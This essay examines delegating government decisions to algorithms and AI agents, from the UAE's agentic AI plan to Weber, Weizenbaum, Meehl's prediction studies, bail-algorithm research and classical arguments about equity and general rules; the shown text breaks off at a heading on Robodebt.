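# Governing without human judgement or emotion, and what delegating decisions to machines does to freedom and identity

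## What it would mean to govern without judgement or emotion

People have long hoped to run government by rule or calculation, so that it doesn't depend on the moods and favourites of whoever holds office. Aristotle described law as reason without desire. Computers have made this hope more practical, and the philosopher John Danaher calls one possible result algocracy, governance in which computer algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. The usual objection, that such a society would be inhumane, is serious but vague.

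The United Arab Emirates is now trying something close to governing without human judgement or emotion. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes a goal, plans the steps and carries them out through other software. The government's notice, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Yet in the same speech Sheikh Mohammed called AI a partner that would "support decisions", a much smaller role, and he named no decision that a machine would take alone. The Cabinet approved a first list of services in May, but Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin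 Rashid, approves federal framework* lists only four broad categories, such as services for residents and services for business.

By late November 2026, the public record showed much preparation but few decisions made by machines. In May the government launched four agents, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. The state news agency, WAM, mostly presented them as help for staff. In its *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026), the customer-service agent finds information for the employee, who then answers. On 13 October ministers were still discussing the phased rollout of agents as a matter for the next phase, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews progress on FedAI* (2026). The wording of the aim has also softened. In August an official, Huda Al Hashimi, offered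 the motto "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November targets models "supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). An office where staff decide and AI assists would meet that target, but not the one set in April.

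At a panel in Dubai in October, Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, came closest to explaining what an agent may decide by itself. He said officials had reviewed all government services and could tolerate some use of AI in about 70 per cent of them, but the risk of a mistake was too high in the rest. According to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, he placed some document renewals at the low-risk end and called any effect on a person's livelihood "a red line". Every agent must also connect to a system that logs its actions, and both people and other agents audit them.

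That distinction may be hard to maintain. A year earlier the labour ministry had announced a system named Eye, which checks the passports, photographs and certificates behind an application for a work permit. The National's *UAE's new work visa process to have more 'A-Eye' and less HR* (2025) reported that it would remove the need for human intervention "except in exceptional cases", though a person or a system would still have to recognise those cases. Checking a certificate is not the same as refusing a permit, but a wrong result could easily lead to a refusal, and people depend on work permits for their livelihood.

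### A claim that arrives late

Suppose a woman loses her job and the law gives her thirty days to claim a benefit. Her claim arrives on day 41. With it comes a letter from a hospital that admitted her on day 5 and discharged her on day 38. (On a plain reading Al Olama's red line would keep this case away from an agent, though he did not mention benefits.)

Calculation means deciding by a procedure whose output is fixed once someone has supplied the inputs and the goal. Here the inputs are two dates. Forty-one is more than thirty, so the answer is no. A clerk with a calendar can do this as well as a computer can, and both are calculating.

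Judgement is deciding a case by weighing its particulars, without a procedure that fixes the answer in advance, so two sensible people might decide the same case differently. A clerk who judges the late claim will ask what the deadline is for, whether a patient that ill could have got a relative to file, and whether filing three days after discharge was prompt or slow.

Discretion is the legal authority to choose among several lawful decisions. A clerk has discretion if the statute allows late claims "for good cause". Without such a clause, she may judge a late claim deserving and still have to refuse it. She may also have discretion but not exercise judgement, for instance if she refuses every late claim to get through her work faster.

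Emotion here means a feeling that something matters, such as pity, anger or fear, which directs a person's attention and inclines them to act. Pity may make the clerk read the hospital letter twice, while irritation at the fourth late claim that afternoon may stop her reading it at all. Emotion and judgement often occur together but are separable, since people can weigh the details of a case without emotion and can also enjoy enforcing a deadline without weighing the details.

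Delegation is giving another person or system a decision that one could have made oneself. The legislature delegates to the ministry, the ministry to the clerk, and the clerk perhaps to a program. Claimants can delegate as well. Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026) reports that the Emirati government plans to offer residents an assistant called Mira from March 2027. Mira will fill in applications and follow them up, but the user will still approve them. With such an assistant, the woman in hospital might have claimed on day 6 by approving the application with one tap from her bed.

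Judgement does not belong only to people, or calculation only to machines, in any obvious way. The clerk with the calendar is a person who calculates, and what newer software does may resemble judgement. A model trained on ten thousand past decisions in which clerks usually accepted late claims that came with hospital letters will probably accept this one, though nobody ever wrote the exception down. A language model can read the letter, pick out the discharge date and produce a paragraph of reasons that a tribunal might find respectable. Whether to call this judgement is unclear. In one sense the model calculates, because its parameters and the input, often with a random draw, determine the output. But nobody can tell the answer beforehand by inspecting that procedure, and the output does respond to the particulars of the case. It seems best to leave the label open and ask what each system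 can take into account. An objection to rigid deadlines does not apply to a system that can make exceptions, though other objections may.

### Weber on administration without hatred or passion

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of government without emotion in his description of human officials in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920. In modern bureaucracy, as he describes it, officials are appointed for their qualifications, work from files, apply general rules within a fixed area of authority and answer to a superior. They act *sine ira et studio*, a phrase from Tacitus meaning "without hatred or passion", and treat all applicants alike.

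Weber thought the gain was enormous. He likened bureaucracy's advantage over older forms of administration to that of machine production over handwork, because bureaucracy is faster, more precise, cheaper and more continuous. It is also predictable, so a merchant or a claimant can work out beforehand what the office will do. He was comparing it with a lord who governs by sympathy, favour and gratitude, and whose subjects have to stay on his good side, not with a kind and perceptive clerk. Compared with the lord's rule, impersonality protects the late claimant, because an official who dislikes her family must handle her letter like anyone else's.

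Weber's official gives up emotion but keeps a good deal of judgement. Weber held that every official act should rest on reasons that others can debate, which may be a rule that covers the case or a weighing of ends and means. He knew the caricature of the judge as a vending machine that takes in the papers and the fee and returns a verdict with reasons attached. He remarked that jurists rejected it angrily, perhaps because a consistently bureaucratic justice would come close to it.

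Weber feared that a bureaucracy, once complete, would be very hard to remove and would work for almost anyone who gained control of it, including an occupying army. Its formal equality can also disappoint the poor, who often want justice fitted to their circumstances. He worried too about how it shapes the people inside it, and in a 1909 speech he described a world of little cogs whose one ambition is to become bigger cogs. In *Parliament and Government in a Reconstructed Germany* (1918) he went further and argued that bureaucracy and the factory machine were together building a housing of bondage, which people might have to live in if they came to value nothing in public life except efficient administration.

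Max Weber wanted politicians to take sides with passion and answer personally for the result, and officials to carry out the policy without acting on their own feelings. An AI agent resembles Weber's official in some ways, since it has no relatives to favour and doesn't lose its temper. But his other requirement still applies, that an identifiable person should choose the ends and answer for them.

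### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum reached a harsher conclusion. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning the user's statements into questions, and he was startled by how readily people confided in it. He subtitled his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* *From Judgment to Calculation*, and he had in mind people who calculate as well as machines. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, traces the theme to Hannah Arendt's remark, which he quoted, that the makers of policy "did not judge; they calculated".

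Weizenbaum distinguishes deciding, which a program can do, from choosing. A program takes each step because some test came out a certain way, and it ran that test for the same kind of reason, until the chain of explanations ends in "because you told me to". The explanation of a human act can end instead in "because I chose to". A clerk who refuses a late claim because of the date has decided. If she accepts it and tells her superior that she thinks a woman just out of hospital had good cause, she has chosen, and she is responsible for defending the choice. Weizenbaum thought that many people spend their working days deciding and hardly ever choose.

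He granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might sometimes get them right. But he wrote that they "ought not be given such tasks" because they would always reach their answers "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He reasoned that a judge understands fear or illness from having lived a human life, and that no amount of information would put a computer in the same position.

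Part of this is convincing. If a program accepts the late claim because applicants from that postcode usually succeed, the result is right, but nobody should accept the reason for it. "Always" is a strong claim, though. A program that accepts the late claim because the hospital stay accounts for 33 of the 41 days seems to have a good reason, even though it has never been ill. The computer scientist John McCarthy complained in a review that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites abuse by those in authority, and Weizenbaum's argument is indeed vague. Weizenbaum also argued more cautiously in the same book that since nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, nobody should *now* give them tasks that demand wisdom. Unlike the stronger prohibition, this one would lapse if machines became wise.

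Al Olama's red line looks like one that can lapse. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reports him saying that it holds "especially at this point" because nobody knows the technology's true capabilities. He also said that human life and livelihood have no dollar value, which sounds more like Weizenbaum, but the reason he gave for excluding services was the risk of error.

Weizenbaum also wrote in 1972 that once no human is responsible for a machine's output, people have no basis for challenging it. The usual answer is that the institution deploying an agent is responsible for harm to citizens. WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026) attributes this view to Gabon's digital minister, and Gulf News attributes it to Al Olama. Under this arrangement the claimant knows whom to blame, but she would still need reasons she could dispute.

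### Three questions that need separate answers

Whether machines would make worse decisions than clerks is mostly a matter of evidence, once people agree on what counts as a mistake. For late claims, the evidence would include wrong refusals, wrong payments, delays and differences in how similar claimants are treated. A fair comparison would use the decisions of real clerks, including those made when they are tired.

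Whether it would be wrong to leave decisions to machines, even if they decided as well as people or better, is a moral question. The woman might get her money promptly without any person ever reading her letter. Weizenbaum would say that such an arrangement is wrong, at least in courts and psychiatry, however well it performs, and evidence of its accuracy could not refute him.

Delegation may change those who delegate, who here are the clerks, the ministry, and the citizens who let an assistant handle their dealings with the state. They may lose a skill or the power to take the task back, or they may simply gain free time. Weber's comparison of officials to cogs in a machine concerns this kind of effect.

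Public argument tends to mix these objections. In a commentary of April 2026, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, called the Emirati plan reckless. They cited automated benefit systems in the Netherlands, Australia and Arkansas that wrongly accused people of fraud, pursued them for debts or cut their care. These cases are evidence about worse decisions, but the commentary also argued that a government owes its citizens a duty of care grounded in human judgement. That argument would be just as strong if engineers brought the error rate below that of the clerks, which would answer most of the complaint about errors. Low error rates therefore answer only part of the commentary, and the three scandals alone cannot show that a reliable system would be wrong.

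Suppose clerks decide 90 of every 100 late claims correctly and a program decides 97 correctly. The program is better at this task, but a claimant may still have a legitimate complaint if nobody reads her letter. Her complaint would not by itself mean that the government should keep the clerks, because with the program seven more people in every hundred would get what the law owes them. A program can also be worse than the clerks without being objectionable in any deeper way. In that case it is like a faulty scale, and repairing it is the whole remedy.

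The better a program's decisions are, the worse the effect may be on the people who delegate to it. Clerks who have to correct its mistakes every morning stay in practice. If it fails only twice a year, they have little reason to keep up their skills, and when it does fail there may be nobody left in the office who knows how to assess a hospital letter.

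## The case for replacing human judgement with calculation

The figures of 90 and 97 correct claims were only an illustration, but researchers have compared human judgement with calculation since the 1920s, and people have seldom done better. The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the first twenty or so of these comparisons in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He distinguished collecting information about a case from combining it. A psychiatrist collects information when she interviews a patient and notes that he seems withdrawn, and she combines it when she concludes from that note, his history and his test scores that he will probably relapse.

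Meehl asked only whether a person combines the same facts into better predictions than a formula does. Those facts can include impressions, since a formula can use a psychiatrist's rating of a patient as "withdrawn". Meehl's version of the case for calculation therefore leaves a role for perceptive people as observers.

### People against formulas

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces comparisons of human judgement with calculation back to 1928, when the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess listed 21 facts, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, and counted how many were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists who had the same facts were slightly better than the count at predicting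 who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also made no prediction in many cases, while the count produced one for every man.

Experts could be no more accurate than a formula even when they had more information. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after reading test results and an eight-page questionnaire and then interviewing each student. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high-school record did about as well for women and better for men. Formulas could also predict well from subjective ratings. In 1941 the researcher Wittman predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock by adding up 30 ratings, including speculative ones such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Her scale correctly identified 90 per cent of the patients who went into remission,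 while the hospital's psychiatrists identified 52 per cent.

Grove later gathered 136 such studies, which compared human predictions about health or behaviour with mechanical ones. A mechanical prediction is one that anybody could reproduce exactly, whether it comes from a cut-off on a single test or from a computer program. The topics ranged from medical diagnosis to parole violations and bankruptcy. He left out studies in which the humans and the formula had judged different people. In most of the studies he included, the humans had all of the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more information than the humans.

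Grove and Meehl counted a study as a win for one side only if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. Formulas did better in 64 studies, people did better in 8, and the other 64 were ties. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find the fields where clinicians do best, but the eight studies in which people did better had nothing obvious in common. Training and experience made little difference. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average. It was substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clinicians were in 6 to 16 per cent. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview, which counts against the view that human judgement is at its best face to face.

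When studies find a formula and human judges about equally accurate, Grove and Meehl favour the formula because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. The saving is a fair consideration, but a claimant who would prefer a person to decide could count the same studies in favour of human judgement, since she would have lost little or no accuracy in them by having a person decide.

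Clinicians often object that statistics describe groups, while each patient is unique. Grove and Meehl ask how a patient would feel if she asked what share of people die in an operation and the doctor told her not to worry about percentages because she was unique. She would rightly want the number. They admit that a real difficulty remains, because every patient belongs to many groups with different death rates, and someone has to decide which group to use.

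Later research has looked more at professionals who see a recommendation and may overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) summarises several such studies. Hiring managers who overrode recommendations often ended up with worse hires. When doctors departed from the guidelines for an irregular heartbeat, measurable differences between patients usually did not justify the decision. However, doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know something the guidelines leave out.

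A formula can also predict poorly. *COMPAS*, a commercial risk score that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables. Yet according to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than badly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Meehl's evidence supports only those formulas that have been tested against the people they would replace.

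### Bias, noise and a sum about prison sentences

Formulas do well partly because they are consistent. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, gave the name noise to unwanted variation between decisions on the same or similar cases. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare it to marksmanship. A team whose shots all land low and to the left is biased, and a team whose shots scatter all over the target is noisy. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman calls the equation that connects the two "completely trivial" and also extremely important:

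mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how far they typically lie from that average. To see why the equation holds, note that each error can be written as the average error *b* plus a deviation *d*, so its square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². Averaged over all the decisions, the middle term is zero because the deviations sum to zero, which leaves *b*² plus the average of *d*².

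Suppose that judges are on average one year too harsh, with a spread of three years. For example, half the defendants might get four years too many and half two years too few. The squared errors, 16 and 4, average 10, which matches the equation's 1 + 9. Now suppose that a rule gives every defendant exactly two years too many. It has no noise, so its score is 4 + 0. On this measure the rule is far better than the judges, although its bias is twice as large. The judges would do better only if the rule were more than about 3.2 years too harsh. Anyone who discovers the rule's bias can also remove the error entirely by subtracting two years from every sentence, whereas no single correction would remove the judges' noise.

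The sum is valid only if each crime has a correct sentence. A parole board's prediction about whether a man will reoffend can eventually be checked against what he does, but there may be no fact to check a sentence against. Two careful judges might give the same burglar four years and six years without either being mistaken. Researchers can still measure the variation by giving many people the same file. Kahneman became interested in noise after seeing how far insurance underwriters differed over identical cases. A defendant can object to being subject to such variation even if nobody knows the right sentence. But without a right sentence nobody can measure bias, so nobody can say that the rule's score is really 4.

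The formula also gives equal weight to errors in either direction. A rule that is two years too lenient scores 4 as well, though most people think it worse to imprison someone for two years too many than for two years too few. If we count only undeserved years and simply add them up, the rule loses its advantage, because both it and the judges impose an average of two undeserved years per defendant (the judges impose four on half of the defendants and none on the others). Squaring gives extra weight to large errors, which seems reasonable for prison, but that is a value judgement that somebody has to defend.

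### Two studies of bail

Bail decisions avoid some of these difficulties. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge is supposed to consider only what the defendant would do if released, not guilt or punishment. In New York, the law has narrowed this further to whether the defendant would return to court.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program on some of the cases to predict from age, current charge and criminal record whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, and tested it on others. Judges had released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants the program rated riskiest, and 56 per cent of those released failed to appear.

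Judges might have known things about the remaining defendants that the program did not. If a judge jails a man, nobody learns whether he would have returned to court. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the older psychological studies largely ignored this problem of missing outcomes, so Meehl's tally may be less reliable than it looks.

They first avoided the problem by considering only extra detentions. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The outcomes are known for the people the most lenient judges released, so one can assess whom a stricter judge should also have jailed. Stricter judges jailed 13 more defendants in every hundred than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and had 18.7 per cent fewer failures to appear. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction by jailing about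 6 more in every hundred.

To estimate the effect of reordering all the decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues had to guess what jailed defendants would have done if released. They assumed that each would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the program could cut failures to appear by about 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jail about 42 per cent fewer people without more failures. These figures would be too optimistic if judges had jailed people for good reasons that the records don't show, but the researchers still found gains when they tried fairly extreme assumptions about such reasons. They presented the figures as a measure of what better prediction could achieve, and expected courts to use a program to advise judges.

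They then trained a second program to predict the judges' decisions, and found that releasing defendants in the order it gave worked better than the judges' actual decisions. This is probably because the program kept the judges' general habits but dropped the noise that varied from case to case, such as the effect of the judge's mood or the defendant's clothes.

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. A simple points system scored each defendant and advised the judge to release or detain them, but the judge was free to disagree. The judges detained 12 per cent of the defendants recommended for release and released 54 per cent of those recommended for detention.

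A judge may overrule the program just because she is more lenient, which isn't a mistake in prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the program at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85 per cent of her defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 85 per cent with the lowest scores.

Some of those low-scoring people had been in jail, so their outcomes were missing too. The near-random assignment of cases helped again. Among all defendants below some risk score, one judge might release 80 per cent, another 90 and another 98. The misconduct rate among those released can be plotted against the release rate, and the line that fits best, extended to 100 per cent, estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below the score went free. Repeating this for many scores gives the program's expected result at each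 judge's release rate.

By this method, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the program when they used their discretion. Their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, to roughly 16 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than if they had released the same share of people at random, though that estimate has a wide margin of error. The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the program.

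This result depends on the extended line. Without using the random assignment, and assuming only the best or the worst about every detained person, the share of judges who did worse could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent. Extending the line is reasonable here because many judges released nearly everybody below most scores, so it doesn't have to extend far. A more cautious version, which extended it only as far as the most lenient judge, still put the share at 87 per cent or more.

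The successful judges overrode the program about as often as the others. In a survey, they said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, none of which the program used, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. Good judges in the first half of the period also tended to be good in the second, so their success was not just luck. But the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to show who the best are, so a court would struggle to leave discretion to the best tenth and take it from the rest.

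These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attended. The study is therefore strong evidence about officials who read files quickly, as many do, but weak evidence about what a judge could learn by listening to someone for an hour.

"Misconduct" in this study meant missing a court date or being arrested again. People who are arrested may not be convicted, and arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do. A defendant may miss a court date because he fled or because he had the wrong day. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the analysis for violent offences alone and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost. None of these analyses included the effects of jail on the people held there. They estimated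 that if everyone had been released, the misconduct rate would have been 14.7 per cent, below the 15.9 per cent among the people whom the judges chose to release. The total number of incidents would still have risen, from about 13 to 15 for every hundred defendants, while another 17 in every hundred would have kept their freedom before trial. Predicting misconduct cannot settle whether that extra freedom is worth the extra incidents.

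The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it was fair to grade them on it. But Kleinberg and colleagues write that judges must also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse when sentencing, so it would be foolish to conclude that a program that predicts reoffending better than judges do could also improve on their sentences.

### The moral case against discretion

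Discretion can be objectionable even where officials are as accurate as a formula, because it makes the outcome of a case depend on which official handles it and in what mood. A 2011 study found that among the fifteen busiest judges in one US Social Security Administration office, the share of disability claims granted ranged from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent. Differences between the claims are unlikely to explain so wide a range, so a disabled person's result could depend more on which judge was assigned than on anything in her medical file.

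Bail decisions also respond to other things that have nothing to do with the defendant. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the weaker judges' release rate fell by about 6 percentage points over the four shifts after a hearing about an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) also found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. The subjects of Weber's lord at least knew whose favour they needed, whereas a defendant has no way of knowing what the judge has recently heard.

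The article *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* states the principle behind this complaint, which is that the law should not treat two people differently because of things neither could control. A calculation automatically meets part of that standard, since it gives the same answer to the same inputs on any day. But many formulas also conflict with the principle. The points system in the mid-Atlantic city used a defendant's age, which nobody can control, and his age at first arrest. Age may well improve the prediction, but a young man whom a court detains partly for being young still has a complaint like that of someone whose judge was in a bad mood, although he can at least find out what counted against him and argue that it shouldn't.

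Judges and programs are harder to compare on prejudice. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their program could reduce both the number of people in jail and the share of them who were black or Hispanic. Angelova and colleagues found that about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than a program did on one measure of fairness, though other measures can conflict with it. A program trained on prejudiced decisions may repeat the prejudice. But it is easier to test than a judge. An auditor can give it thousands of files that differ in only one detail, and officials can then adjust it.

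In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese argues that automation would fulfil the two main purposes of administrative law, the body of law that governs public agencies. These are to keep agencies faithful to what elected legislators decided and to base their decisions on expertise. Automation would serve expertise by making predictions more accurate. It would also help keep agencies faithful, because an agency that relies on thousands of officials risks some of them shirking, taking bribes or following their own preferences, while a program has no interests of its own. Programs also need a goal in precise mathematical terms, and Coglianese expects this to push legislators to say more clearly what they want.

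Coglianese doesn't think the duty to give reasons prevents agencies from using programs to make decisions. An inspector who fines a food company for a warm storeroom has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but not explain how it works. An agency could similarly defend a program by describing its purpose and showing that it performs at least as well as the old process. This defence is weaker for benefits decisions, because everyone agrees what temperature is, whereas a claimant whose illness the program did not accept as "good cause" may dispute what it was measuring. If the statute says only "good cause", someone also has to define the term for the program, and that person then exercises discretion over every claimant at once. Coglianese acknowledges that his argument depends on that person answering to the public.

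Coglianese's own reservation is about empathy. An automated state might be smarter and fairer than the present one but leave people with no one to listen when it makes decisions that matter greatly to them. He notes that American courts would probably not object. Under the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits, they weigh the individual's interest, the risk of error and the cost to the government. They give no weight to being heard, so a program that makes fewer mistakes for less money would pass easily.

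Coglianese's remedy is a right to human empathy in place of a right to a human decision. A right to a human decision would bring back the disability judges with their very different rates, and human officials aren't always kind. He would let programs decide, and officials would use the time saved to talk with people. He quotes an estimate that American federal employees now spend only 2 per cent of their time communicating with people outside their agencies. The psychologist Paul Bloom, however, doubts that empathy is a good guide even when officials have it.

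The purpose of the conversation is less clear. If the official who hears about the 33 days in hospital can send the claim back with new information, she is helping to collect the facts, as Meehl would have wanted, and the claimant may get a different answer. If she can only offer sympathy, some claimants will be grateful and others will feel that the office is trying to placate them.

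## Why general rules go wrong in particular cases

A 30-day deadline suits most claimants but fails one who spent 33 days in hospital. Plato and Aristotle both thought that any general law would fail somebody in this way, however carefully lawmakers wrote it. If they were right, better statistics cannot entirely correct this failing in decisions made by calculation, because it comes from settling the answer before anyone has seen the case.

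### Plato and Aristotle on the limits of law

In Plato's *Statesman* (1925 translation), the main speaker, a visitor from Elea, argues that the best ruler is someone who truly knows how to govern, whether or not he uses laws. He considers law inferior because people and their actions differ and human life is always changing, so no simple rule can suit everybody for all time. He compares law to a stubborn, ignorant man who lets nobody disobey or question his orders, even when someone has thought of something better.

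A general rule can go wrong because people differ or because circumstances change. A single deadline for everyone ignores the difference between the healthy and the sick. A deadline that suited everyone when claims went by post may be pointless once people claim by phone.

The visitor explains that cities still have laws for the same reason that trainers in Athens give a whole class the same exercises. A trainer can't work out what suits each person's physique, so he orders what will do most of the class good. A lawmaker can't sit beside each person all his life and tell him what to do, and if he could, he would hardly bother to write laws. Written law also resembles the instructions that a doctor leaves for his patients before a journey. If the doctor comes back early and finds that a change in the weather calls for different treatment, it would be ridiculous to hold him to his earlier instructions.

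The visitor accepts an alarming consequence of this argument, which is that an expert ruler may force people to act against the law, and may even kill or banish citizens, if this makes the city better. But the ruler must really have the knowledge, and the visitor thinks that very few people ever could. Later in the dialogue, also known as Plato's *Politicus*, he therefore recommends as the next best thing that nobody be allowed to break the law in any respect. Laws rest on long experience, and he thinks ignoring them would do far more damage than following them. On this view the clerk, who is not one of those rare experts, should refuse the late claim.

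Aristotle allows the clerk more discretion. *Of equity*, a chapter of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, starts from the fact that every law is general, while on some matters no general statement is always correct. The legislator writes a rule that holds in most cases, knowing it will not hold in all. Aristotle places the defect in "the nature of the subject-matter", which is human action, rather than in the law or the legislator. When an exception comes up, it is right to correct the law as the legislator would if he were present, and as he would have written it if he had thought of the case. Aristotle calls this correction equity and compares it to the flexible lead ruler that masons used in the Lesbian style of building, which bends to the shape of each stone.

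Equity in this sense requires the clerk to ask what the legislature was trying to achieve, which is narrower than doing whatever seems kind. If it set the deadline so that the ministry could check claims while employers still had their records, eleven days probably do no harm, and she should accept the claim. If it set the deadline to save money by excluding anyone who was slow, that purpose gives her no reason to help. Real legislatures often have several purposes or never discuss the point, so two honest clerks may disagree about what the legislature would have wanted.

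A legislature can also write the exception into the law, so that the deadline does not apply to anyone in hospital. But one man may miss the deadline because he spent the month at his daughter's hospital bed, and a woman may miss it because her papers burned with her house. Aristotle's argument implies that legislators will never quite finish adding such exceptions. But he says only that general statements go wrong on some matters, and on others people may prefer to accept a rule's mistakes. For example, few people want an official to decide which seventeen-year-olds may vote, even though some would vote more wisely than their parents.

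In Aristotle's *Rhetoric* equity also means looking at a person's intentions as well as the act, and at the whole story more than any one detail. Aristotle says that people invented arbitration for this purpose, because an arbitrator goes by equity and a judge by the strict law. (Some of his other advice there, such as remembering benefits more than injuries, is closer to mercy.)

### Law as reason without desire

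In Book III of the *Politics*, Aristotle asks whether the best man or the best laws should rule, and gives the arguments for each. The supporters of kings appeal to medicine, as Plato did. They think it absurd to bind any skilled person to written rules, and note that even in Egypt a doctor could change the treatment after the fourth day, or earlier at his own risk.

The supporters of law reply that officials, unlike doctors, do many things from spite or favour. A doctor earns his fee by curing the patient, so he has no reason to depart from the rules out of friendship. If a patient suspected that his enemies had bribed the doctor, he would rather be treated from a medical book. Even doctors call in other doctors when they are ill, because they don't trust their own judgement about themselves. The supporters of law say that letting a person rule adds "an element of the beast", since passion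 warps the minds of even the best rulers, whereas law is reason unaffected by desire.

The two books are compatible. Because a rule is general, it gives the wrong result in some cases, but an official who decides case by case can err out of friendship, enmity or anger. Which mistakes are worse depends on the subject and on the official. The compromise in the *Politics* is that law should settle whatever it can, and officials trained in the law should settle the rest. Preferably several officials should decide together, since a group is harder to corrupt and its members are unlikely to all get angry at the same time.

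Evidence from the courts favours giving officials only a small part in decisions, since most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse by overruling the program. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a professor will go to the cinema tonight, as he does most weeks, when he has just broken his leg. Meehl agreed that anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, but warned that clinicians think they see such exceptions far more often than they occur. Officials therefore need the power to make exceptions, but should probably use it less often than they feel inclined to.

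### Vehicles in the park

The standard modern example comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), in which the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a rule has a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, where the words alone do not settle the answer and somebody has to choose.

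The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller answered with a case from the rule's core. As Schauer recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller asked what should happen if a group of patriots wanted to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but one on a pedestal seems to do none of the harm the ban was meant to prevent, so the rule covers more than its purpose requires.

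A rule can also cover less than it was meant to. Notes on the dispute from Pomona College describe how a fixed test of what counts as a vehicle might keep out a child's large battery-powered car but let a helicopter land. Hart replied that critics who seized on such cases were exaggerating. Most laws apply clearly to most situations, which is why people can follow them without a lawyer.

Hart was right about that, but clarity does not help with Fuller's truck or the late claim. A claim made on day 41 clearly misses a 30-day deadline. A programmer can remove the penumbra by defining "vehicle" so exactly that every object either is one or is not, but the definition may still keep out the memorial. Vagueness and a poor fit with the rule's purpose are different defects, and computers are much better at fixing vagueness.

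A rule that covers too much is also easier to correct than one that covers too little. Hardly anyone has cause to complain if the park keeper lets the memorial in, but if she fines the helicopter pilot, he can fairly object that no rule prohibited him from being there. An official who makes exceptions in people's favour therefore needs less justification than one who extends a penalty to cases the legislature forgot, although leniency with public money costs taxpayers.

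### Robodebt

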